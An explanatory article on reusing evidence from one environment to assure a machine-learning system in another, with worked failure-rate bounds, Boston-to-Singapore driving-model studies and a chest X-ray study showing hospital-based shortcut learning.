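# Using training and operating data from one environment to assure a machine-learning system in another

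## Why evidence about a learned system is tied to its environment

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians or tumours, developers collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. If the system's mistakes could hurt people, a developer or regulator usually wants a safety case before anyone relies on it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Much of that evidence consists of records, such as how many scans the system has read correctly or how many kilometres it has driven without a crash.

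Training and operating data always come from a particular environment, which may not be the one where the system will be used. A company may test a car in one city and launch it in another, or a hospital may buy a model trained on another hospital's patients. Software reliability researchers have long asked how strongly data from one environment supports claims about a system in another, and the question is harder to answer for learned systems.

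### Two uses of data

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a learned model as a mapping f from inputs to outputs, which a learning algorithm builds from a finite set of training examples. Training is meant to bring f close to the true mapping g, which gives the correct output for every input but is usually unknown. f has a good chance of agreeing with g where the examples are dense, but training does not ensure that they agree where examples are sparse or absent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it, and a Chinese sign is outside what the developers planned for.

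In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) calls a related difficulty the specification paradox. Developers use machine learning for behaviour they cannot specify, so the training data stand in for the specification. This makes it hard to state the conditions under which the resulting system is safe. Drawing the test data from the same source makes the problem worse, because the test set will probably lack whatever the training set lacks.

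Developers use data both to train a system and to support a claim about how often the finished system fails. For the second use, they hold back some data from training. A change of environment affects the two uses differently. A self-driving car may drive worse in snow if its training data cover snow poorly. If the test data cover snow poorly, the car may still drive well in it, but nobody has grounds for saying so. Adding snow images to the training set may improve the car, but it doesn't reveal the failure rate. Developers could measure that rate with a thousand test drives in snow, though the drives would not improve the car.

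Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures in hard or suspicious cases so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which imitates real use to support a claim about it. The number of faults found in debug testing is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The harm a fault does depends on how often use triggers it, which depends on the environment as much as on the software.

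### Describing an environment

Engineers of automated vehicles distinguish between two kinds of domain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of declared conditions under which a system is designed to operate safely, such as motorways in daylight with no more than light rain. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions the system will actually meet where its owner deploys it, including how often each occurs. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) treats the ODD as a specification of the vehicle and the TOD as a description of a place. The standard states that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs in a TOD, and therefore calls for fallback manoeuvres for when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

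*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a TOD as a probability distribution because risk depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs. Winter and summer in one city can contain the same kinds of scenario at different frequencies, and so expose a car to very different risk. Reliability engineers call such a distribution an operational profile. It assigns a probability to each situation a system may meet in use.

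An environmental assumption is a statement about the conditions of use that training, testing or a safety claim depends on, such as "lane markings are white" or "rain makes up 5% of driving". In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) express a safety claim as a contract under which the output must meet certain guarantees for every input that satisfies the assumptions. The contract does not apply in a city with yellow lane markings, so the old evidence does not show whether the system would meet the guarantees there.

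### The sum behind a failure rate

As Pai points out, a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its errors are therefore systematic, but Zhao gives two reasons to speak of a failure probability. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce, such as not knowing all the inputs on which the car fails. The second is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the world, such as whether the next trip will run into hail, and remains even when the probabilities are known.

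Both authors define the failure probability in the same way. Go through every possible input, mark it 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not, multiply by the probability of that input, and add up the results. Nobody can list every image that a car's camera might produce, so in practice assessors group inputs into conditions:

failure probability = Σ P(c) × r(c), summed over all conditions c

P(c) is how often condition c occurs, and r(c) is the failure rate within it. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use this form for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. For these systems, the conditions are plant incidents that engineers have listed in advance, and testers can simulate each in the right proportion. No such list exists for city driving. Burton and Herd stress that nobody can characterise P(c)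 perfectly for a task like this, so every measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. They call the difference between the two rates the assurance gap.

Grouping all rain together also makes the rate r(rain) depend partly on the old city's weather, as well as on the car. The rate is an average over drizzle and downpours, weighted by how often each fell while the data was being collected.

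### How two environments can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the data came from and the one the system encounters in use. X denotes an input and Y the correct output.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X), the right output for each input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In prevalence shift, the frequency of each outcome or class changes. For example, a disease may be more common at a second hospital but look the same on a scan. The sum covers this case if each class is treated as a condition. A model that misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones is wrong about 2.1% of patients where 1% are sick, and about 3.6% where 20% are sick.

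Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y|X). For example, the same scan may require a different answer because doctors have changed the diagnostic criteria. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, call this concept shift and use "conditional shift" for a change in how a disease looks. They rank concept shift as the most severe kind of shift because the relation the model learned no longer holds. Finally, an unseen condition occurs in the new environment but is absent from the old data.

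Real changes of environment tend to mix these kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues give a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift, citing different vehicles, weather and road layout. But part of that shift seems to be conditional, because a car facing the same view of an empty two-way road should drive in the opposite lane in Britain.

### Two cities

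Suppose a driving system works in city A, where 95% of scenarios are dry and 5% rainy, and its owner wants to launch it in city B, where 60% are dry and 40% rainy. A scenario is a short stretch of driving, such as one junction, that ends in success or failure. Suppose also that someone knows the failure rates exactly, and that they are the same in both cities: 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, in the dry and 10⁻⁴ in rain. Then:

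City A: 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.45 × 10⁻⁵

City B: 0.60 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.40 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵

The car fails about three times as often in B, although it handles each kind of weather exactly as before. The only remaining uncertainty is aleatory uncertainty about which scenarios will come up.

In practice nobody knows the rates. Suppose instead that the evidence is a record of 100,000 scenarios in city A without a failure. A car with the true rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ would produce such a record about 23% of the time, so the record isn't suspicious. If the chance of failure per scenario is q, the chance of N scenarios in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after N trials without a failure, 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For city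 A the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The rule assumes that the scenarios are independent of one another, that somebody noticed any failure that occurred, and that future scenarios follow the same distribution as those already tested. Bishop and Povyakalo quote the last of these as the first assumption for such testing in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Scenarios in city B follow a different distribution, so the bound from city A does not apply there.

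If rain in B is like rain in A, the bounds for the separate conditions do carry over, and the analyst can recombine them in B's proportions:

| Condition | Share in A | Share in B | Clean scenarios in A | 95% bound on failure rate | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 60% | 95,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rain | 5% | 40% | 5,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total for B is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, nearly nine times the bound for A. It is also a weaker claim, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so they hold together with at least 90% confidence. Almost all of the increase comes from rain. The record contains few rainy scenarios and B's weather gives them more weight, so the total can rise even if the car is no worse in rain than it was before.

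Bishop and Povyakalo derive a somewhat tighter bound that keeps the full 95% confidence. It is tighter because a car as bad as the separate bounds allow in both dry and rainy conditions would have been unlikely to produce a clean record. Their method finds the worst combination of failure rates that is consistent with the whole record. Unless a condition has almost no tests, that combination puts all the failures into the condition whose share grows most from A to B. Rain's share grows eightfold, so the bound for B is 8 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A's 100,000 scenarios therefore give the same bound as 12,500 in B, made up of all 5,000 rainy scenarios and 7,500 of the dry ones. The other dry scenarios are surplus.

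A fairly small number of extra tests, run where the old data are thin, restores the lost certainty. Another 35,000 clean scenarios in rain would return B's bound to 3 × 10⁻⁵, though it would take 700,000 scenarios in A to encounter that many in rain. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example that starts with 3,000 tests and a bound of 10⁻³. Moving ten percentage points of use to a class with only six tests raises the bound fortyfold, but with 300 extra tests on that class, it rises only to 2.2 × 10⁻³.

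B's proportions are estimates. If half of B's scenarios could be rainy, given the weather records, the tighter bound becomes 3 × 10⁻⁴.

### Weighting individual records

Analysts can make the same correction record by record, without tabulating conditions first. Importance weighting gives each record x from A the weight

w(x) = P_B(x) / P_A(x)

and averages the weighted outcomes. A rainy scenario in the example gets a weight of 8, and a dry one 0.63. The method suits covariate shift, as Abdelsamea and colleagues explain, because it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct outputs has stayed the same. Zhao notes a use for it within a single environment too: testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in service, then reweight the results into an unbiased estimate of the operational failure probability.

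Weighting reduces precision, and the effective sample size measures by how much. The usual formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For A's record it gives about 27,900, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 27,900 scenarios from B.

It would be a mistake to put that number into the rule of three, because the resulting bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ can be too low. If all its failures happened in rain, a car with that failure rate in B would still get through A's 100,000 scenarios without a failure about one time in four. The weighted average doesn't help with a failure-free record either, because zero failures give an estimate of zero under any weights. For such a record, the 12,500 relevant scenarios are the safer count to use in the rule of three.

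Importance weighting also requires overlap between the environments, meaning that every condition that occurs in B must also occur in A. Otherwise P_A(x) is zero for some conditions and their weights are undefined. If a condition is very rare in A but not in B, its weight is very large and the result depends mostly on a few records.

### Floods, and a different kind of rain

Now suppose 0.1% of B's scenarios take place on flooded streets, which robotaxis have encountered in service, and A's record contains no floods. The rest of B's scenarios are split between dry and rain in the same proportions as before. The sum gains a third term, 0.001 × r(flood). Without a further assumption, A's data are consistent with any value of r(flood) from 0 to 1, so the term could add as much as 10⁻³. This raises the bound for B from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to almost 1.3 × 10⁻³.

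More driving in A would not help, because the bound would stay above 10⁻³ even after ten million clean scenarios had reduced the dry and rain terms to a combined 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

General measures of similarity between environments can miss this. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares test scenarios with a TOD using measures that include total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of conditions. Between A and B, the distance is 0.35 without floods and 0.3506 with them, but the bound grows almost fivefold when floods are included. A small distance between two environments therefore gives little reassurance about rare events.

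Direct evidence about floods would shrink the term quickly. A hundred flood tests without a failure would bound r(flood) at about 3% and its contribution at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Bishop and Povyakalo make a similar point for fifty very infrequent kinds of demand on a protection system. Requiring at least five tests of each kind adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 already needed to claim 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. But somebody has to think of floods beforehand. Assuming, for example, that the car will detect standing water and stop can also shrink the term, but A's record cannot confirm that assumption.

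A changed failure rate within a familiar condition is harder to notice, because the table looks complete. Suppose rain in B falls mostly in downpours, and the car's true failure rate in rain there is 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. The overall failure rate in B is then about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, well above the bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and no step of the calculation would have revealed the problem.

Using finer conditions sometimes solves this problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems made of several language models, requires the assessor to define classes so that the demands within each are similar in difficulty. Suppose 500 of A's 5,000 rainy scenarios were downpours, and downpours make up half of B's rain. Treated as a separate condition, downpours account for 0.5% of driving in A and 20% in B, a fortyfold increase, and the tighter bound for B becomes 1.2 × 10⁻³. This bound is easier to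 defend than the earlier one but much less useful, because each split makes the data from A more comparable with B but leaves less of it in each class.

No split helps where the correct response has changed, or where B's downpours are heavier than any in A's record, because reweighting corrects only how often each condition occurs. To support a claim about how the car performs in B's rain, the owner has to test it there or argue that the rain is no worse than A's. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, current practice is often either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it. They propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states some beliefs, including how sure they are that the new environment is no worse than the old one, and the method gives the lowest confidence in a claim that any prior consistent with those beliefs allows.

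## Driving models trained in one city and tested in another

The car in the two-city example failed more often in city B only because B had more rain. A real learned model may also drive worse when the roads change. Researchers can measure this with public recordings of a car's sensor data and the path its human driver took. One widely used collection, nuScenes, covers Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes protocol trains and tests models on scenes from both cities, so an ordinary nuScenes score is weak evidence of how well a model would drive in a city missing from its training data.

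### From Boston to Singapore

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive, a model that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. They trained it only on the Boston recordings, which make up 55.8% of the nuScenes training data, and then ran it on recordings from three Singapore districts.

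Planning error is the distance between the planned position and the position the human driver reached. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recorded scene. Both are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Place | Planning error | After adaptation | Collision rate | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
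| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Planning error, measured as distance from the human path, roughly doubled in every district, but the collision rate rose about tenfold in Queenstown and fiftyfold in Holland Village. One-North and Queenstown have almost the same planning error, yet One-North's collision rate is more than four times as high. Planning error is therefore a poor guide to collisions. A developer who tested only in Queenstown would have badly underestimated the rise in collisions in Holland Village.

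The exact ratios are unreliable because the results come without frame counts or confidence intervals. A rate of 0.01% is one plan in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting an upper bound of 0.01% would require 30,000 independent plans without a collision, and successive frames of one drive are far from independent. Fang and colleagues also tested the Boston model on Singapore scenes with heavy interaction between road users, which make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. On these scenes, its collision rate was 1.15% with the original images, 0.51% with artificial fog and 0.19% with altered brightness. The rate was probably lower in fog because the set is so small that a few collisions either way change it, not because fog made the model safer.

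*RoCA* (2025) also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore and found much smaller errors. The baseline had errors of 0.544 m and 0.114%, and RoCA's own method reduced them to 0.492 m and 0.096%. Even the baseline's planning error in Singapore is lower than the one Fang and colleagues measured in Boston. Differences in training and scoring can evidently matter as much as the change of city.

### What differs between the two cities

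Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, the same conditional shift as between America and Britain. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the drop in performance between cities this shift explains. They trained a driving policy, a model that chooses a vehicle's next movement, on Boston recordings from another dataset, nuPlan. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 55.77% of Boston scenarios and 42.25% of Singapore scenarios.

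Wang and colleagues then mirrored the Singapore scenarios so that traffic drove on the right, but the Boston policy's success rate rose only to 43.96%. A policy trained in Singapore gained about as little when the Boston scenarios were mirrored, going from 36.67% to 38.20%. Driving on the wrong side did cause some failures. In one Singapore scenario, the Boston policy steered two approaching vehicles to their right, and they met head-on after 3.3 seconds. But most of the loss seems to have other causes. Wang and colleagues point to junction layout, traffic density and lane width, and show the Boston policy drifting off Singapore's narrower roads.

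### Adapting the model during the drive

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, from unlabelled inputs. Fang and colleagues propose a version that uses the uncertainty of the model's perception outputs, such as whether an object is a pedestrian, and the gap between the car's current position and the position the model had predicted for it.

At each step, the method adjusts a small set of parameters (7,680 of about 86 million in SparseDrive) to reduce both quantities. It keeps the new values close to a running average of earlier ones and rejects any update that doesn't improve the position prediction. It resets the parameters to their original values at the start of each new scene.

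In One-North this removed 45.5% of the increase in collisions over Boston, but in Holland Village it removed only 8.0%. For planning error, the share of the increase removed ranged from 9.9% to 35.6%. Collisions and planning error both remained well above Boston's levels in all three districts.

The gains may also be smaller in a deployed car. A human drove the car throughout the nuScenes recordings, so its actual position continually gave the model information, after a short delay, about how people drive in Singapore. A planner controlling the car would be comparing its predictions with the results of its own steering, which probably carry less information. Fang and colleagues also ran a simulation with the planner in control, using ten routes and noisy images. Adaptation reduced the number of routes with a collision for three of five models, but the test involved no change of city. Where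 several configurations were available, they reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation.

Better position prediction doesn't guarantee a safer plan either. When another model, UniAD, was tested on noisy images, adapting it with the position signal alone recovered 20.2% of the lost planning accuracy but slightly increased the collision rate. Adaptation also makes old evidence harder to reuse, because the adapted model is not quite the one that produced that evidence.

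### Adapting to a city from its map

A developer can instead adapt the model before launch. The usual way is to record people driving in the new city and fine-tune the model, meaning that its training continues on the new recordings. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of these demonstrations. Their method, NOMAD, works as follows:

1. Train a starting policy on human driving in the old city by behaviour cloning, which teaches it to copy the recorded driver's next movement.
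2. Obtain a lane-level map of the new city, with the direction of traffic, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density.
3. Generate traffic scenes by placing vehicles on the mapped lanes at safe distances, each with a starting speed and a goal further along the road. Wang and colleagues made eight scenes for each of 3,200 map segments.
4. Let copies of the policy drive all the moving vehicles in a simulator. A vehicle gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to score more.
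5. During this training, penalise the policy for abandoning movements that the starting policy considered likely, so that it keeps driving in a human way.
6. Save versions of the policy along the way and choose one.

Training took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on 800 recorded Singapore scenarios of nine seconds each. Success means coming within two metres of the goal in that time. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how closely the simulated speeds, gaps and road positions match those of local human drivers.

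| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston demonstrations, no adaptation (zero-shot transfer) | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| 3,200 Singapore demonstrations, behaviour cloning only | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of selected versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

NOMAD cut failures from 57.7% of episodes to 7.7%. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, as failures that involved leaving it fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. Failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Practice on the new map matters, since extra self-play in Boston helped far less when the resulting policy was moved to Singapore.

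Wang and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning of the Boston policy on Singapore demonstrations. Their closest comparison is a policy trained first on 3,200 Singapore demonstrations and then with the same self-play. It did modestly better than NOMAD, so the demonstrations helped, but much less than the self-play did.

It's less clear how much of this improvement came from correcting for the change of city. The starting policy failed in 44% of scenarios even in Boston, and its success rate was 13.5 percentage points lower in Singapore. NOMAD raised that rate by at least 45 points, so much of the gain came from fixing weaknesses the policy already had in Boston. A policy trained from scratch by self-play on the Singapore map, without any Boston data, reached about 99% success but scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on realism. The Boston data mainly contributed a human style of driving.

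Some of NOMAD's inputs in this experiment came from local driving data. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic, and used the highest starting speed in each recording in place of missing speed limits. In practice, traffic sensors could supply the density and posted limits could supply the speeds. Moderate errors in the density figure made almost no difference to success, but large ones clearly reduced it.

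The success rate is also a weak measure of safety. The simulator's settings let a vehicle continue after a collision, so a vehicle could hit something and still count as a success if it reached its goal. The policy receives the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so the test does not cover camera errors. All the Singapore scenarios come from one district, one-north, and the SparseDrive results differed greatly between districts. Wang and colleagues present NOMAD as a way to adapt a policy with few resources and do not claim that the adapted policy is ready for the road.

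NOMAD can train a policy for Singapore without Singapore demonstrations, but only recorded Singapore scenarios showed that the training had worked.

### A smaller loss on a different task

In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much milder effect. Ozone is a research platform that converts traffic recordings from different sources into one format. The team trained a model on data from two cities and tested it on a third, for every combination of cities. The model sorted near misses into types, such as rear-end and head-on, and predicted crash risk.

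For conflict types, the F1 score was 0.91 within a city and 0.83 across cities. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For crash risk, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The area under the curve is the probability that the model ranks a random risky case above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Zheng and colleagues divide each cross-city score by the within-city score and call the result "transfer efficiency", which was 91% for conflict types and 92% for crash risk.

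The contrast with SparseDrive is partly due to the tasks. A rear-end conflict looks much the same in any city, while the right path through a junction depends on local rules and road layout. Ozone's common format also removes differences in coordinates and units before the data reaches the model, and training on two cities gives the model more varied data than training on Boston alone.

The rest comes from the choice of score. In Holland Village, the share of SparseDrive's plans without a collision fell from 99.99% to 99.49%. That is a transfer efficiency of 99.5%, better than Ozone's, although collisions became fifty times as common. Conversely, if the crash-risk scores are measured from the level of guessing, the model's advantage fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so it kept only about 81%. A safety claim concerns the rate of rare failures, and a ratio of average scores can hide a large change in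 that rate.

### A bound on the error in a new environment

Theory offers a more general account of what can go wrong. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the first version of a well-known bound in 2006. For a model h that answers yes-or-no questions, trained in environment A and used in B, a later form of it is:

error of h in B ≤ error of h in A + d(A, B) + λ

The distance d(A, B) depends on the class of models considered, such as every possible setting of one neural network. Any two models in the class may disagree with each other at different rates in A and in B, and d(A, B) is the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in A and B that any single model in the class can achieve.

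The proof uses the model that achieves this smallest total, h*. Whenever h is wrong in B, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of h in B is at most the error of h* in B plus their disagreement rate in B. Their disagreement rate in B is at most their disagreement rate in A plus d. In A, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates in A. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

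Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, because measuring disagreement between models doesn't require the correct answers. A common approximation is to train a classifier to tell inputs from A and B apart. A large distance weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that the model will fail. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on NOMAD's scenes, using nine features such as vehicle spacing and speed. The classifier separated the generated scenes from the recorded Singapore ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.993, yet policies trained on the generated scenes succeeded in around 90% of the recorded ones.

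A small distance can mislead more dangerously, because the error in B can still be high if λ is high. Suppose that images from cities A and B have the same distribution, and that 10% of them show an empty road with no clue to the country. The model has to say whether the car belongs in the left or the right lane. If people drive on opposite sides in the two cities, a model that is perfect in A will be wrong about every one of those images in B. The distance and the model's error in A are both zero, but its error in B is 10%. No single model can be right about these images in both cities, so λ is also 10%.

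If both cities drove on the same side, the unlabelled images would be identical and λ could be zero. Only the correct labels from B distinguish the two cases. A safety claim that relies on the bound therefore makes the environmental assumption that one model could do well in both cities. The developer can support this assumption with traffic law or road standards, or check it by collecting labels in B. But a representative set of labelled data from B would also let the developer measure the model's error there directly, without the bound.

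The bound is also too loose for the failure rates that matter in driving. In the earlier two-city example, the share of rain differed by 0.35 between the cities. If two models in the class disagree exactly when it rains, d is at least 0.35, and the bound on the car's failure rate in city B is more than a third. The actual rate there was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Importance weighting gives a much tighter estimate when its assumptions hold.

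### Fog, snow and brightness

For a change in weather, λ may well be small. Fog changes the image but not the position of the car ahead, so one model could in principle be right in both clear and foggy conditions, unless the fog hides the car completely. The shift is then mostly covariate shift, but a model trained on clear images may still fail on foggy ones.

Fang and colleagues added artificial fog, snow and brightness changes to nuScenes images at the highest of five severity levels. The streets and the traffic stayed the same, which isolates the effect of the image far better than a change of city does. Collision rates before any adaptation were:

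| Model | Original images | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |

All three models performed worst in snow. Fog hardly affected UniAD but more than tripled ST-P3's collision rate, so a developer can't take fog's effect on one model as evidence of its effect on another.

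Artificial fog only approximates real fog. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) takes object detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes and tests them in fog, rain, snow and at night. But tests on real images are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one established fog dataset, Foggy Driving, contains 101 images. Even if a detector made no mistakes on them, the rule of three would only bound its failure rate at about 3% per image.

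The same paper, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, explores a remedy that leaves the detector unchanged. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, and the method sets that threshold separately for each weather condition. A lower threshold in fog finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. The method aims to bound the expected share of missed objects, which requires labelled examples from each condition, and real bad-weather data is scarce.

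### Whether these tests predict real collisions

The SparseDrive results come from open-loop tests. The model outputs a path at each recorded moment, but the recording continues as the human drove it. If the model steers slightly towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the car in its lane. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the model's path, and small errors can build up into situations that the recorded drivers never encountered.

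*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe path because the human driver took a different one, and the other road users in these tests typically don't react to what the model does. The weakness of closed-loop results is that they depend on the details of the simulator and of the software that steers the simulated car.

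The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing can change which model ranks first. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models using both tests, and VAD came first in open loop while UniAD came first in closed loop. AD-MLP came last in both, so open-loop results can at least help to rule out poor planners.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published results of eight methods on two benchmarks, the open-loop NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the methods in the same order. NAVSIM's progress score, which measures how far the car gets along its route, had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving. The correlation for its collision score, which looks most relevant to safety, was only 0.45, too weak to rule out chance with eight methods.

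Part of the reason may be that the closed-loop score also rewards progress. Methods that avoided collisions by driving very cautiously ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly and running out of time. A weak correlation with the closed-loop score therefore doesn't prove that the open-loop collision measure predicts closed-loop collisions poorly. Simulated collisions can also be wrong. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which adapted models on Singapore scenes and tested them on 70 unseen scenes from Boston, reports a few false collision signals in its simulator.

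None of these comparisons includes crashes on public roads, so even a perfect correlation would only show that two substitutes for real driving agree. The Boston and Singapore experiments are good evidence that a change of city can make a model drive worse, and they help identify the causes. They do not give a crash rate for Singapore. Evidence on how crash rates vary between cities has to come from vehicles in service.

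## Medical models moved to other hospitals and clinics

Recorded drives are a poor substitute for real ones because a driving model's mistakes change what happens next on the road. A model that reads scans has no effect on the scan, so a hospital can run it on past patients and compare its answers with what doctors eventually found. Medical researchers call this test external validation when the patients come from a place or period that supplied none of the training data. The results show that a new hospital can differ in its scanners, working habits and even definition of a disease, as well as in its patients.

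### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

An early example concerns pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, holding back a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. Indiana supplied only test images. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the same ranking measure as in the crash-risk test:

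| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did clearly worse at the other large hospital. Neither showed a significant drop in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval for the NIH model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough that a real drop could easily go undetected.

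The model trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the combined test set, far above any other score in the table. But it scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the models trained on one hospital, so it had hardly improved at finding pneumonia within either hospital. Almost all of the gain came from comparing patients in one hospital with patients in the other.

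### How a difference in disease rates becomes a shortcut

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labeling standard was also looser for the Mount Sinai images than for the other two sets, since an image counted as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

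A model can exploit this difference only if it can tell where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

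Training then favors a model that uses the hospital as a clue. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, for a Mount Sinai image and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, for an NIH image, a ratio of about 43. By Bayes' rule, two patients whose lungs look equally suspicious should get very different scores if they come from different hospitals. A network that learns this makes better predictions on the pooled data. Held-out images from the same two hospitals cannot expose the problem, because using the hospital as a clue improves predictions on them too.

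The hospital an image came from is a strong clue to whether it shows pneumonia. In the combined test set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would rank the sick patient higher in about 73% of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and each such tie counts as half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

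The clue does not help the model predict pneumonia at a third hospital. Indiana's images vary in brightness or compression, and some may look more like Mount Sinai's than others, but there is no reason for those patients to have more pneumonia. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease.

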